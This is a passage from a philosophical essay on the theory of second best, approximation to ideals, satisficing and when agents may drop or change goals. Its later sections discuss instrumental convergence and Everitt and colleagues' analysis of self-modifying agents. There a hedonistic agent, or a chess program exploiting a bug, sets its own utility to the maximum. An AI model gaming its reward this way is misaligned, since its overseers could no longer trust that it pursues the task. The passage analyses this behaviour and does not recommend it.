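The agent has to maximize F subject to this constraint as well as the original one. Let Hᵢ be the rate at which a change in xᵢ alters the difference between the two sides of the new constraint. Let β and μ be numbers that reflect how much value the original constraint and the new one cost the agent at the margin. The best point then satisfies

Fᵢ / Fₙ = (β × Gᵢ + μ × Hᵢ) / (β × Gₙ + μ × Hₙ)

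If μ is zero, the new constraint has no marginal effect on value and the original conditions still hold. Otherwise, the original condition for xᵢ holds only if Hᵢ/Hₙ happens to equal Gᵢ/Gₙ. Each variable now affects value in two ways, directly and by making the new constraint easier or harder to meet. The first-best conditions include only the direct effect, so an agent who keeps satisfying them will usually miss an improvement. Apples had this second effect in the fruit economy, because their price influenced how many coconuts people bought.

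The theorem is that once one ratio condition fails, the others are in general no longer desirable, even if they are still attainable. This holds whether the first condition is impossible to satisfy or merely remains unsatisfied. Lipsey and Lancaster also stated the theorem more strongly, writing that an agent reaches the second best "only by departing from all other optimum conditions". As Wiens points out, their proof shows only that the second best does not *necessarily* satisfy the other conditions. "Second best" here means the best option that remains, which might be forty-seventh in the agent's ranking.

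### Two worked examples

Wiens applies the theorem to ideals of society. Let e, f and s measure equality, freedom and security on scales from 0 to 1, and let the value of a society be

F = e × f × s

A society that entirely lacks one of the three is therefore worthless. They also compete, in that every possible society satisfies f + e²s² = 1. The first-best ratio conditions are

f/s = 2se² and f/e = 2es²

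Multiplying the first equation by s and the second by e turns both into f = 2e²s². Substituting this into the constraint gives 3e²s² = 1, so e × s is about 0.577 and f is 2/3. The value of the ideal society is about 0.385. Wiens gives equality and security as 0.76 each, but any pair with the same product gives the same value.

He then supposes that freedom must be twice as high relative to security as the first condition requires, so f/s = 4se², or f = 4e²s². The constraint now gives 5e²s² = 1. Freedom rises to 0.8, e × s falls to about 0.447, and value falls to about 0.358. Many societies tie for second best, including one with equality at 0.5 and security at 0.89 and one with equality at 0.75 and security at 0.6. All of them violate the condition linking freedom and equality. Wiens concludes that we should not satisfy that condition even though nothing prevents us from doing so.

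The calculation is right, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Both conditions reduce to f = 2e²s², so a society with some equality and some security satisfies either both or neither. The example therefore cannot show that satisfying the remaining condition would be a mistake.

Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, gives an example that can. Someone's welfare from a apples, b bananas and c cherries is ab + bc + ca, and the available combinations satisfy

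a + b²c² + (b² + c²)/4 = 1

One first-best condition links apples to cherries. The other links bananas to cherries and, for positive quantities in this example, holds only if b equals c. If the condition linking apples to cherries must be off by a factor of two, keeping b equal to c is still possible, but it is no longer the best choice.

| Choice | Apples | Bananas | Cherries | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
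| First best | 0.577 | 0.668 | 0.668 | 1.218 |
| Remaining condition kept | 0.300 | 0.790 | 0.790 | 1.097 |
| Second best | 0.328 | 0.626 | 0.946 | 1.108 |

The choice in the middle row satisfies more of the ideal conditions than the one below it, and its quantities of fruit are closer to the first best (a straight-line distance of 0.33 rather than 0.38). Yet it gives about 1% less welfare. The theorem does not imply that this difference has to be large.

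### What the theorem does not show

The theorem is about ratios, and its conclusion may not hold for an agent that cannot reach the ideal *level* of one variable. In Wiens's model, if equality cannot exceed 0.6, the best response is to raise security to about 0.96 and leave freedom at its ideal level of 2/3. Wiens counts this as a departure from the ideal balance of freedom and equality, but f = 2e²s² still holds and value is still 0.385, because the limit rules out only some of the societies that were tied for best.

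Wiens also considers a case in which equality and security require giving up more freedom, replacing the original constraint with f + 2e²s² = 1. Freedom again stays at 2/3, while equality and security fall to about 0.64 each if they are kept equal. As one would expect, the society has less of the two goods that have become harder to obtain. Wiens therefore rejects the common view among political theorists that any obstacle to an ideal makes surprising departures from it likely.

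The theorem does not cover several familiar counterexamples to approximation. Its proof uses rates of change, so it requires smooth functions. Hammerton and Patra note that this excludes variables such as the colour of a car. It also excludes the pension rule with a threshold. The ratio conditions describe only interior optima, so they do not apply to the host who serves pure white wine, which is an endpoint because the share of red cannot go any lower. These cases show, independently of the theorem, that the nearest option can be a poor one.

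The theorem also loses much of its force when F and G are separable, meaning that each function is a sum of terms that depend on only one variable. The ratios F₁/Fₙ and G₁/Gₙ then depend only on x₁ and xₙ, so changing any other variable does not affect the new constraint. Hᵢ is therefore zero for those other variables, and the ratios among them stay as they were in the first best. A ratio between one of them and x₁ or xₙ can still change. According to work that Wiens cites, separability would be surprising in an economy with thousands of products.

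Daoust lists some signs that variables are not separable. They may work only together, as a car and petrol do, one may replace another, as a second car replaces a damaged one, or they may spoil each other, as driving and drinking do. In a simpler case from Hammerton and Patra, experts advise a man trying to stop drinking to attend meetings of Alcoholics Anonymous, avoid his alcoholic friends and get rid of his whisky, but the nearest meeting is too far away. He still has good reason to take the other two measures, unless they are useful only if he attends meetings. The theorem shows only that this form of reasoning is not guaranteed to be right, which does not make his reasoning a mistake.

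### Superset and its replacement

In his book *Utopophobia* (2019), Estlund tried to identify the mistake in general terms, without relying on the theorem. He formulated a principle called Superset, according to which, if a set of conditions is valuable when all of them hold, then meeting another of the conditions, while keeping those already met, always adds value. The heart patient's pills are a counterexample, since taking one pill is no better than taking none. For Estlund, the fallacy of approximation is to rank partial successes by Superset merely because the full set is valuable.

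Hammerton and Patra agree that Superset is false but deny that everyone who approximates relies on it. One reason is that Superset cannot handle matters of degree. A saver who prefers contributing $900 to contributing $500 because $900 is closer to $1,000 is approximating, but a $900 contribution is not a $500 contribution plus an extra condition. Another reason is that an option can resemble an ideal by lacking something. If a buyer wants a cheap, safe car in any colour except blue, a red car is closer to the ideal than an indigo one, though it does not have all the indigo car's features.

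Their main objection is that Superset turns approximation into a deductive argument with a false premise. People who approximate often know that the nearest option is sometimes not the best, and mean only that it probably is. Restricting Superset to a particular field, such as medicine, would not help much, because a single exception would still make it false. Someone who knew enough to rule out exceptions would usually know what the options were worth, and would not need to compare them with an ideal.

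Hammerton and Patra therefore replace Superset with a three-step argument. The agent identifies the properties that matter to value, ranks the options by their similarity in those properties, and then infers that their values probably follow the same order. The strength of the last step depends on α, the probability that the two rankings agree. If a foundry sells plain gold pieces by weight, α is 1 for a ranking by weight. For gold jewellery, α is lower because craftsmanship also affects the price, but weight is still a useful guide. If the pieces include an antique sovereign and a bangle once worn by Princess Diana, weight is a very poor guide to price.

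This account explains why approximation can be reasonable and where it may go wrong. An agent might choose the wrong properties, describe the options incorrectly, misjudge their similarity, rank them badly, or overestimate α. The heart patient ranks the options badly by assuming that each pill adds value by itself.

But the account has little to offer when options involve trade-offs. It counts one option as nearer to the ideal than another only if it has every relevant property that the other has, to at least the same degree, and has some property that the other lacks or has less of. In an example from the political philosopher Robert Goodin, the ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce. A new silver Ford matches it in two of three respects, and a year-old black Mercedes matches it in none, so anyone who counts matches will choose the Ford. Hammerton and Patra reply that the Ford is not really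 nearer, because the Mercedes is more luxurious. By the same rule, however, the Mercedes is not nearer either. They advise a buyer who cares most about luxury to compare the cars on luxury alone. This is sensible, but the buyer is then relying on what she values, and resemblance to the Rolls-Royce adds very little.

### Closeness in things that matter for their own sake

Perhaps approximation fails only because the features in these examples are not what the agent ultimately cares about. Nobody values pills or market prices for their own sake. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, asks what happens if we describe states by their intrinsic goods instead, meaning goods that are valuable in themselves. He assumes that such goods are separable, so the value of a state is

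V(x₁, …, xₙ) = V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ)

This is not enough to make the nearest state the best. In Schwarz's example, the ideal value of x₁ is 7, where V₁ is 100, but only values below 6 are available. Among these values, V₁ may be highest at 2. If nothing else is affected, the agent should then choose 2, although 5.9 is much closer to 7. Daoust describes a similar case as a curve with a low peak, then a dip, then a higher peak. An agent between the low peak and the dip who cannot get past the dip should return to the low peak, even though this means moving away from the ideal.

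Schwarz therefore adds that each Vᵢ should be monotonic, so that having more of an intrinsic good is always better. He finds it plausible that the achievable state closest to the ideal is then the best one. These assumptions rule out his earlier example.

A simple case shows that more is needed. Let there be two goods, x and y, each with a maximum of 10, and let

V = 10x + y

This function is separable, and more of either good is always better. The ideal is (10, 10), which is worth 110. Suppose the agent can have only (6, 9) or (9, 4). The straight-line distance to the ideal is √(16 + 1), or about 4.1, from the first and √(1 + 36), or about 6.1, from the second. The first is also closer by the sum of the two shortfalls, 5 against 7. But (6, 9) is worth only 69, while (9, 4) is worth 94.

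Monotonicity guarantees that a state is better than any state it *dominates*, as a consumer's larger bundle is better than a smaller one. If (9, 9) were available, it would be better than both other states. When one attainable state dominates all the rest, it is both the nearest and the best. But monotonicity does not determine which state is better when the agent must give up some of one good to get more of another.

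A medical example that Wiens credits to Estlund shows the difference. A patient should take an ounce of each of two liquid medicines, and the doctor explains that more of either is always better, up to an ounce. If only half an ounce of one is left, the patient should take it with a full ounce of the other. But if the patient can tolerate only an ounce and a half in total, the doctor's advice does not settle which medicine to reduce, or whether to reduce both.

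One could rescue Schwarz's suggestion by measuring distance in value. For (6, 9), the shortfalls in the two terms are 40 and 1, a total of 41. For (9, 4), they are 10 and 6, a total of 16. The state with the smaller total is now the better one, but only because the total is the value lost, so calling the best state the closest just restates that it is the best. Other distances can rank a worse state as closer even when the shortfalls are measured in value. Shortfalls of 5 and 5 give a straight-line distance of 7.1, less than the 8 for shortfalls of 0 and 8, but they lose more value in total (10 rather than 8).

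Separability is also a substantial assumption. Wiens's product of equality, freedom and security is separable for the purpose of ranking when all three are above zero, even though the value of more freedom depends on how much equality and security there is. Ranking societies by e × f × s gives the same order as ranking them by log e + log f + log s. Some interactions cannot be removed like this. If two pills help only when taken together and each does harm alone, adding the first is bad without the second and good with it, and no sum of separate terms can produce that order.

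### Political and epistemic ideals

Political philosophers disagree about whether a society that cannot become fully just should resemble a fully just one as closely as it can. In *Utopophobia*, Estlund (2014) argues that the parts of an ideal society often work only in combination. Suppose people ought to be much more impartial than they are. The best institutions for impartial people might not include some schemes that compensate victims of injustice, since these might encourage people to think of themselves as victims. Abolishing those schemes while people are still partial would make society more like the ideal in one respect, but it could be disastrous.

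Wiens argues that the theorem's optimum conditions correspond to the principles a political theory arrives at, not the assumptions it starts from. On this view, many political philosophers misread the theorem when they apply it whenever an assumption behind an ideal is false. John Rawls's theory, for example, assumes a closed society whose members have a sense of justice. Its principles include equal basic liberties and the difference principle, by which inequalities must benefit the worst off. On Wiens's reading, a society that fails to secure equal liberties should not necessarily try to satisfy the difference principle. Open borders alone do not lead to this result, because they violate one of the theory's assumptions rather than one of its principles.

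Wiens thinks the theorem poses a serious problem for those who defend an unreachable ideal as a target. He writes that we cannot reasonably expect the best state short of the ideal to be the one closest to it. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which shows that the two states can differ but not how often they do. Someone who knows that closer states are usually better in a particular field can reasonably expect the closest state to be the best one there, even without a proof.

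A defender of approximation can use this gap to recommend it as a default, to be dropped when there is evidence against it. On this view, we should compare options by the features that matter and treat features that interact as a single unit. The heart patient would count the two pills as one treatment, and nobody would compare wines by how red they look. A reformer could also judge approximation by how a long series of reforms turns out, since one bad step does not discredit the whole series. Examining every option afresh is also difficult, especially for governments with little time and incomplete information.

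The strength of this defence depends on how much the agent already knows. Choosing the right features requires some, but not all, of the knowledge about value that approximation was supposed to make unnecessary. For example, a patient can learn from a leaflet that two pills must be taken together without knowing how bad it would be to take only one.

Another argument for approximation is that getting closer to an ideal may make it easier to reach, or teach people more about it. The first benefit is part of continuation value, so it depends on some chance of reaching the ideal, as with the unfinished bridge. What people learn may be useful even if the ideal can't be reached.

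A similar debate concerns ideals of belief. Many philosophers hold that a perfectly rational person would have fully coherent beliefs and respond correctly to all the evidence. Since nobody does, they often say that people should come as close as they can. Others deny this, appealing to the theorem of second best. Daoust mentions Andy Egan, who argues that people with imperfect ways of forming beliefs need not combine all their information into a single body of belief, even though ideal thinkers would.

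Daoust finds that the theorem often does not fit these arguments, because their ideals are lists of features and do not come from maximizing anything under a constraint. He also separates several meanings of "approximate": getting close to the ideal levels, obtaining nearly as much value, matching as many features as possible, and preserving as many relationships as possible. If none of a host's hundred expected guests will come, the host should not bake cake for a hundred just because the ideal party had that feature. Preserving the relationship of one piece per guest is more sensible, since the host would then bake none. The theorem threatens this more plausible kind of approximation, which preserves relationships.

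To apply it to belief, Daoust uses Julia Staffel's proposal that irrationality comes in degrees. If someone knows that a coin is fair, a confidence of 0.49 in heads is closer to rational than a confidence of 0.1. On the squared measure that Daoust uses, the errors are 0.0001 and 0.16. He then imagines a thinker called Anna, whose confidence in A is a, in B is b and in not-B is c. She knows that A and B are independent and that the chance of both is 0.5. Her distance from full rationality is

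(a × b − 0.5)² + (b + c − 1)²

The first term is her error about the chance of A and B together, and the second is her failure to make her confidence in B and not-B add up to 1. She can still reach a distance of zero when there is a limit on how she can combine these attitudes. When Daoust adds a constraint that violates one of the ideal ratio conditions, the smallest distance the agent can reach is about 0.02. She reaches it with a confidence of 0.892 in A, 0.701 in B and 0.235 in not-B. These values also violate the other ratio condition.

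Anna's best attitudes are as close to full rationality as she can get, since she is minimizing that distance, but they abandon a relationship that holds in the ideal. She therefore approximates the ideal in one sense but not in another, and the instruction to "get as close as possible" does not specify which sense to follow. The constraints in the example are artificial, so it does not show how often real people face such a choice.

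Daoust's other application is to research communities, which need diverse methods, trust in each other's results, and criticism. Money spent on one is not available for the others, and the three interact. Scientists cannot criticize work they have not read, and criticism is more effective when they use different methods, though this can make it harder to trust each other's conclusions. If a community is stuck with too little diversity, the balance between trust and criticism that would be best under ideal conditions may not be best for it. Nobody knows the exact functions involved, so a funding agency can use the theorem as a reason to doubt the ideal balance, but not to decide whether to pay for more criticism or less.

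## How do approximating, replacing and giving up a goal differ?

The theorem of second best concerns which of the remaining options best serves an agent whose values stay fixed. People who cannot have what they want often respond in other ways, such as looking for the closest thing to it, asking for less, taking up a different aim, or coming to feel that they never wanted it much. These responses can produce the same behaviour, but they differ in whether the agent has changed her plan, her goal or her utility function.

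### One pianist, five responses

Suppose a pianist called Ines wants a career as a concert soloist, but an injury has stiffened her left hand and made that impossible. She could still compose for films, accompany singers, give small recitals of easy pieces, or leave music. On a scale where leaving music is 0 and a solo career is 1, she gives composing 0.7 and accompanying 0.5. Small recitals get only 0.3, because they would keep reminding her of what she has lost.

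If Ines chooses the *best feasible state*, she composes. Her plan has changed, but she still prefers a solo career to everything else.

If she *approximates*, she gives the small recitals, because they put her alone on a stage with a piano. Again, only her plan has changed. But she chose it because it resembles her goal, and she gets 0.3 when she could have had 0.7.

She might instead *lower her aspiration level*, which is how valuable an outcome must be for her to accept it. Before the injury, she would accept nothing below a solo career. Now she takes the first post worth at least 0.5, so if a singer offers her work before a film studio does, she becomes an accompanist. She still ranks the outcomes the same way, but she has changed her rule for when to stop looking.

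She might *adopt a new goal*, such as writing the score for a feature film. This changes which states count as success, but not necessarily her utility function. She may have chosen the goal only because composing is her best remaining option and a definite target helps her work. If she has also come to care more about film music, her utility function has changed too.

Finally, she may *stop wanting* the solo career, so that its utility falls from 1 to, say, 0.4. The political theorist Jon Elster discussed such changes in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Philosophers call the resulting wants adaptive preferences. Elster distinguished them from the wants of someone who deliberately tries to shape her own character, since the fox does not choose to change his mind and may not notice that he has.

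| Response | What changes | What Ines does now | What she does if her hand recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible state | Plan | Composes | Returns to solo playing |
| Approximation | Plan, chosen by resemblance | Gives small recitals | Returns to solo playing |
| Lower aspiration level | Stopping rule | Takes the first post worth 0.5 or more | Returns if someone offers her the chance, but may not look for it |
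| New goal | Goal-state, and perhaps utility function | Works on a film score | Depends on whether her utilities changed |
| Ceasing to want | Utility function | Composes | Goes on composing |

An observer who sees Ines composing cannot tell which of the three responses she has made, because her choices among attainable states don't show how much she values an unattainable one. The observer could learn more by asking whether she would hypothetically give up composing for a lottery with a chance p of a solo career and a chance 1 − p of leaving music. If a solo career is still worth 1 to her, she should accept whenever p is above 0.7. If it is worth 0.4, she should refuse even when p is 1.

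A real recovery is a less clear test than the table suggests. An adaptive preference may disappear once the obstacle is gone. Ines would then return to the stage as if she had never stopped wanting to perform. If she has instead learned that touring is lonely, her new preference should survive the recovery. To tell whether her desire to perform had returned or had been there all along, an observer would need to know what she would have chosen before she recovered.

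If Ines stops wanting a solo career, composing is still her best attainable option, so she loses nothing she could have had and may feel less regret. This holds only if the career really is impossible. Suppose surgery has a 0.8 probability of restoring her hand, but lowers her utility by 0.1 whether or not it works. With her old preferences, the operation has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.84, well above the 0.7 she gets from composing now. With her new preferences, she would compose whether or not it worked, so the operation's only effect on her utility would be to lower it by 0.1. An agent who wrongly believes her goal is impossible, and stops wanting it, also loses her reason to check whether she is right.

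### Settling for what is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced aspiration levels into the theory of choice in 1955, for agents who cannot list and compare all their options. An agent *satisfices* if it stops searching once it finds an option that meets its aspiration level. In Simon's account, the level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are not.

Reinhard Selten later developed a theory of aspiration adaptation for agents with several goals that they cannot weigh against one another. Such an agent has a separate aspiration level for each goal. When it cannot meet all of them together, it lowers the one it is most willing to compromise on, and when it can do better, it raises the most urgent one. Ines might require a certain income, a certain number of concerts and a certain number of evenings at home. If she cannot have all three, she might give up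 some concerts first, without having to decide how much income a concert is worth.

Whether settling in this way is rational depends on what the agent would have to know in order to do better. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, compares satisficing with a sophisticated form of optimizing that takes the costs of search into account. The optimizer goes on looking as long as

(chance of finding something better) × (how much better) > cost of looking

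If Ines has an offer worth 0.5, and searching further would lower her utility by 0.03 but give her a one in five chance of an improvement of 0.2, she should keep searching, because the expected gain of 0.04 is more than 0.03. But she may not know these numbers, and finding them out might take more effort than the answer is worth. A satisficer only has to compare the offer with her aspiration level. Schmidtz says that a search may stop at the same point under either rule, but for different reasons.

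Schmidtz argues that satisficing can be rational because making one part of life go as well as possible (a local optimum) can prevent life as a whole from going as well as possible (a global optimum). Someone who spends a year looking for the ideal toothpaste, or working out the ideal time to stop looking, has less time for everything else. House-hunters therefore limit their search, either by setting a time limit, such as a month, or by deciding what sort of house will do (an aspiration level). They can also revise these limits. A buyer who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes may decide she was too pessimistic and raise her standards, while one who has seen nothing tolerable in two weeks may lower them. Schmidtz suspects that an aspiration level works best for people who know exactly what they want, and a time limit for people who do not.

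This defence does not cover someone who has both options in front of her. If a seller who prefers more money receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time, she cannot justify taking the lower one by saying it is satisfactory, because the higher one is satisfactory too. Likewise, if the film studio and the singer both ring Ines on the same morning, her lower aspiration level gives her no reason to choose the singer. The philosopher Michael Slote disagrees, arguing that a person of modest wants may rationally accept less than the best. He thinks a seller may take a good offer at once even if waiting a few days for a better one would involve no cost or risk. Schmidtz replies that taking the early offer seems sensible only because waiting is risky in real housing markets.

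Schmidtz also distinguishes satisficing from moderation, which helps to tell a lowered aspiration level from a lost desire. Moderation concerns how much a person wants, while satisficing concerns how she goes about getting it. Someone who aims to make a million dollars by the age of thirty and then stop is a satisficer with immoderate wants, and someone with small wants may look for the best way to meet them. People sometimes aim lower without wanting less. In one of his examples, a young lawyer who wants to be as good as possible sets out to become as good as her mother, because she knows how to go about that. She has replaced her goal, at least for now, to serve her original preference.

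### When no option is best

Some goals can be approached forever. Schmidtz borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of EverBetter Wine. The wine keeps improving, so however long its owner has waited, waiting another day would be better. Suppose, for illustration, that drinking it on day t has a utility of t/(t + 1) and never drinking it has a utility of 0. Drinking it on day 9 is then worth 0.9, and drinking it on day 99 is worth 0.99. The utility rises with each day of waiting but never reaches 1.

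The goal of drinking the wine at its best is logically impossible, because no such day exists. Under expected utility theory, the owner should choose the option with the highest expected utility, but there isn't one. He also can't compare the value of stopping with the value of continuing, because no plan for continuing is the best. If he decides each morning by asking whether waiting is better than drinking, he always waits and never drinks the wine, which is the worst outcome.

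The philosopher Cliff Landesman posed a similar puzzle about a charitable trust that can do more good the longer its trustees let it grow. At 5% a year above inflation, a million becomes about 1.6 million in ten years and 131 million in a hundred. If the good it can do grows at the same rate, the trustees should always wait another year, but then they never help anyone.

Adding a risk of loss does not necessarily produce a best date. If the trust has a probability q of collapsing each year before it pays out, one year's delay multiplies the expected payment by 1.05 × (1 − q). If q is 4%, this is 1.008 and waiting is still always better. If q is 5%, it is 0.9975 and the trustees should pay out today. There is a best date later than today only if growth slows, risk rises or needs become less pressing over time, all of which are likely in practice.

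An aspiration level gives the wine's owner a day to drink it. If he decides that 0.99 is good enough, he drinks on day 99 and gives up less than 0.01 compared with any later day. But he can't defend 0.99 as the best level, because 0.999 would have been better. And if the utility of the wine on day t were t, there would be no limit to how much more he could gain by waiting, whatever level he chose.

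Schmidtz suggests that the owner limit himself to this year and drink on New Year's Eve. He admits that nobody could defend choosing that day over the next one. But the owner can defend choosing some day, because the only alternative is to wait forever. This argument justifies ending the wait but not any particular date, so it would justify drinking tonight just as well. It also fits awkwardly with Schmidtz's own condition that a choice is rational only if the agent recognized no clearly better reasons for an alternative. New Year's Eve meets that condition only if the choice in question is whether to pick a day at all.

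There may also be no best plan in ordinary cases, because adding errands to a plan can make it worth more. Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, describes an office robot that must deliver a document to one of two offices, where the first delivery is worth more than the second. If the deliveries are worth 10 and 8 and recharging the battery is worth 5, then delivering to the second office and recharging is worth 13, which is more than only delivering to the first. But delivering to the first office and recharging is worth 15, and a worse delivery with two extra errands might be worth even more. Pollock concludes that a rule against adopting any plan that has a better competitor would rule out nearly every plan. Even if a robot with a finite life has a best plan for its whole life, it could not find that plan in time to make its deliveries.

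### Treating a near miss as a total loss

Nate Soares, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, uses the phrase "failing with abandon" for missing a target and then no longer trying to stay close to it. For example, a person who meant to be asleep by midnight notices at a quarter past that she is still playing a computer game, decides that it is too late now, and plays until four. A dieter who has eaten 2,300 calories instead of 2,000 may likewise decide to have dessert because the target is already missed. Soares advises people to remember who set the target and why, and then ask whether they would still like to miss it by only a little.

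The player's reasoning would be correct for some utility functions. Suppose that being asleep by midnight is worth 10 and that each hour of play after midnight is worth 1. If nothing else matters to her, then at a quarter past the 10 has gone, and she should play for as long as she can. Now suppose that lost sleep also does harm, equal to twice the square of the hours lost. Going to bed b hours after midnight is then worth

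b − 2b²

Going to bed at a quarter past twelve is worth 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125, and going to bed at four is worth 4 − 32 = −28. She loses the same 10 for missing midnight in both cases. Her mistake is forgetting that she chose midnight because she wanted sleep, and that she can still get most of it.

All-or-nothing functions describe some goals. A traveller who misses the last train by a minute has no reason to keep running. But people may also adopt such a function by accident through the way they word a goal. Pollock considers a planetary rover whose designers have given it the general goal "Always avoid sandstorms". If a storm catches it in the open even once, it can no longer achieve that goal, so a rover that pursued only that goal would have no reason to shelter from the next storm. Pollock would rather have it adopt a new goal of finding shelter each time it detects a storm. Similarly,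 a dieter can set a target for each day instead of aiming for an unbroken record for the year.

An agent who will miss a goal has to consider why she wanted it before deciding whether to get as close as she can. Getting close makes sense for the sleeper, because harm grows steadily with lateness, but not for the town with the unfinished bridge, where three spans out of four are worse than none.

### Is it ever irrational to drop a goal?

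So far, Ines has had no choice about losing the solo career. Suppose instead she could keep a goal but decides to abandon it. Many writers on artificial intelligence think a rational agent would avoid this. They hold that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, a claim known as instrumental convergence. One of these is supposed to be keeping the final goal, since an agent is more likely to achieve something if it continues to want it.

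Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. Their claim concerns means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, rather than ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Suppose that Ines can drop goals at will, and that on Monday she has the goal of finishing a film score on Tuesday. She does all the work that the score requires on Monday, then drops the goal that evening. On Tuesday she goes to the beach instead of finishing the score, but finishing it is no longer her goal. So she never fails to take a required means to a goal that she has at the time.

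Southan and colleagues claim only that dropping a goal does not in itself make an agent irrational about means. They do not predict that agents will drop their goals, and they can accept that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely.

The obvious reply is that Ines still has the goal on Monday evening, when she decides to drop it, and she knows that she won't finish the score without it. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to something she wants at that moment. If she burned her only copy of the music that evening, we would call her irrational without waiting to see what she wanted on Tuesday.

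Southan and colleagues accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to deprive itself of means it will need. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent no longer has that goal by the time it fails to achieve it. Critics answer that the agent is irrational earlier, when it passes up the means, rather than when it fails.

The critics are right if, on Monday, Ines wants the score finished regardless of how she feels about it later, because dropping the goal prevents that. But if she wants to finish it only on condition that she still cares, as someone may plan to have cake tomorrow if she still wants it, dropping the goal does not frustrate her desire. Some goals are conditional in this way, but it is hard to believe that all are. A parent who wants her child to be safe next year, for example, wants this even if she herself stops caring.

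Expected utility theory supports the critics when utilities attach to outcomes, since an agent then ranks its options, including the option of changing itself, by the preferences that it has when it chooses. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what follows for idealized agents that can rewrite their own utility functions. They compared three kinds:

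- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It does best by switching to a function that gives every outcome the maximum of 1. With a discount factor γ, this is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9, and nothing can be worth more.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, but does not take into account that changing itself will change what it does later. It is indifferent between changing and not changing, and may damage itself by accident.
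- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, and foresees how a changed self would act. It makes no change that would lead it to act worse by its present standards.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that discovers a bug that lets it permanently set its own utility to 1. A hedonistic program would use the bug, but a realistic one would not, because it expects that its later self would then stop trying to win. An earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only when doing so strictly increases value. Everitt and colleagues showed that the result holds without that restriction.

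These proofs assume that the agent judges the future by its present utility function. The two sides disagree about whether rationality requires this, so the proofs alone do not refute the timing argument. They do show how much the assumption matters, since an agent that drops it can end up satisfied with anything.

The disagreement also shrinks when the goal is out of reach. The theorem about realistic agents restricts only what they do in situations that actually arise, so it allows changes that would make a difference only in situations they will never meet. If Ines's hand cannot recover, ceasing to want a solo career is such a change, and her old preferences give her no reason to resist it. They do give her a reason if there is some chance of recovery, because once she stopped wanting the career she would pass up an operation that is worth having by her present standards.

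### Ignoring the objective in order to reach it

An agent that judges by its present preferences can still have a reason to stop aiming at its goal, if aiming at it makes it harder to reach. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested this idea with simulated robots in a maze. An evolutionary algorithm produced the small neural networks that steered the robots. Such an algorithm tries many candidates, keeps the best, varies them slightly and repeats.

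The usual way to pick the best is by progress, which here meant how close to the exit a robot was when its time ran out. The mazes had dead ends that ran towards the exit and stopped just short of it. A robot in one of these scored well, but like the climber below the wall, its descendants could improve only by going back and taking a route that at first scored worse.

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, *novelty search*, takes no account of distance from the exit. It rewards a robot for ending up somewhere new. The novelty of an end point x is its average distance from the k most similar end points among current robots and an archive of earlier ones:

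novelty(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)/k

If k is 2 and the nearest end points are 1 and 3 units away, the robot's novelty is 2. Once many robots have ended in a dead end, another that ends there has very low novelty, so the search moves on to other parts of the maze. Lehman and Stanley also used the method on a simulated two-legged walker. An algorithm that rewards distance may favour a walker that throws itself forward and falls, which is a poor start for learning to walk. Novelty search soon exhausts the ways of falling over, and after that a walker has to stay upright to do anything new.

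According to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*, the researchers ran the evolution from scratch 40 times in one of the maze tests. Lehman and Stanley report that novelty search significantly outperformed searching for the objective in both the maze and the walking task. A later paper, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, concludes more generally that the more ambitious an objective is, the less an agent can learn from whether it seems to be getting closer.

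The researchers' goal and utility function did not change in the maze, so "abandoning" is a strong word for what they did. They wanted a robot that reached the exit, and they checked whether each candidate had reached it so that they would know when to stop. They gave up a measure of progress, the straight-line distance to the exit, which was a bad guide to the chance of success. Distance along the passages would have been a better guide, but to measure it they would have needed to know the way through already.

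The conditions also favoured the method. A robot in a small maze can end up in only a limited number of places, failed attempts in a simulation use few resources, and anyone can recognize the exit. Lehman and Stanley recommend novelty search mainly for problems where progress is deceptive and the range of possible behaviour is limited. A person with one career of a few decades can try far fewer things. In a maze with no exit, novelty search would never meet its stopping condition, but it would still produce a varied collection of robots that a researcher might use for something else.

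## Can it be rational to pursue a goal one knows to be impossible?

Many philosophers think nobody can rationally pursue a goal while knowing that it is impossible, and that people who appear to do so either have some hope left or want something else. For example, a researcher who keeps searching a maze with no exit, for the sake of the robots, is arguably no longer pursuing the exit. Other philosophers think people sometimes have good reason, or even a duty, to pursue impossible goals. The dispute is about agents who are certain to fail whatever they do, not those who are merely unlikely to succeed.

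### No means to an impossible end

On a common view, acting rationally means choosing suitable means to one's ends. Nothing is a means to an impossible end, so an agent who knows that its end is impossible has no basis for choosing one action over another for the sake of that end. The earlier test for making one more attempt leads to a similar conclusion, even when it also counts the attempt's other effects, worth E. If success has probability p and would add V to the agent's utility, and the attempt costs c, then trying changes expected utility by

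p × V + E − c

If p is zero, V drops out, and the attempt is worthwhile only if E is greater than c.

The philosopher Larry Laudan applied the argument from means and ends to science in *Science and Values* (1984). He thought rules of scientific method depend on aims. One of his examples, cited in Freedman's *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism* (2006), is that "avoid ad hoc hypotheses" is short for "if you want very risky theories, avoid ad hoc hypotheses". Different aims would support different rules, so Laudan needed a way to criticize aims. He proposed that scientists should abandon any aim they find utopian.

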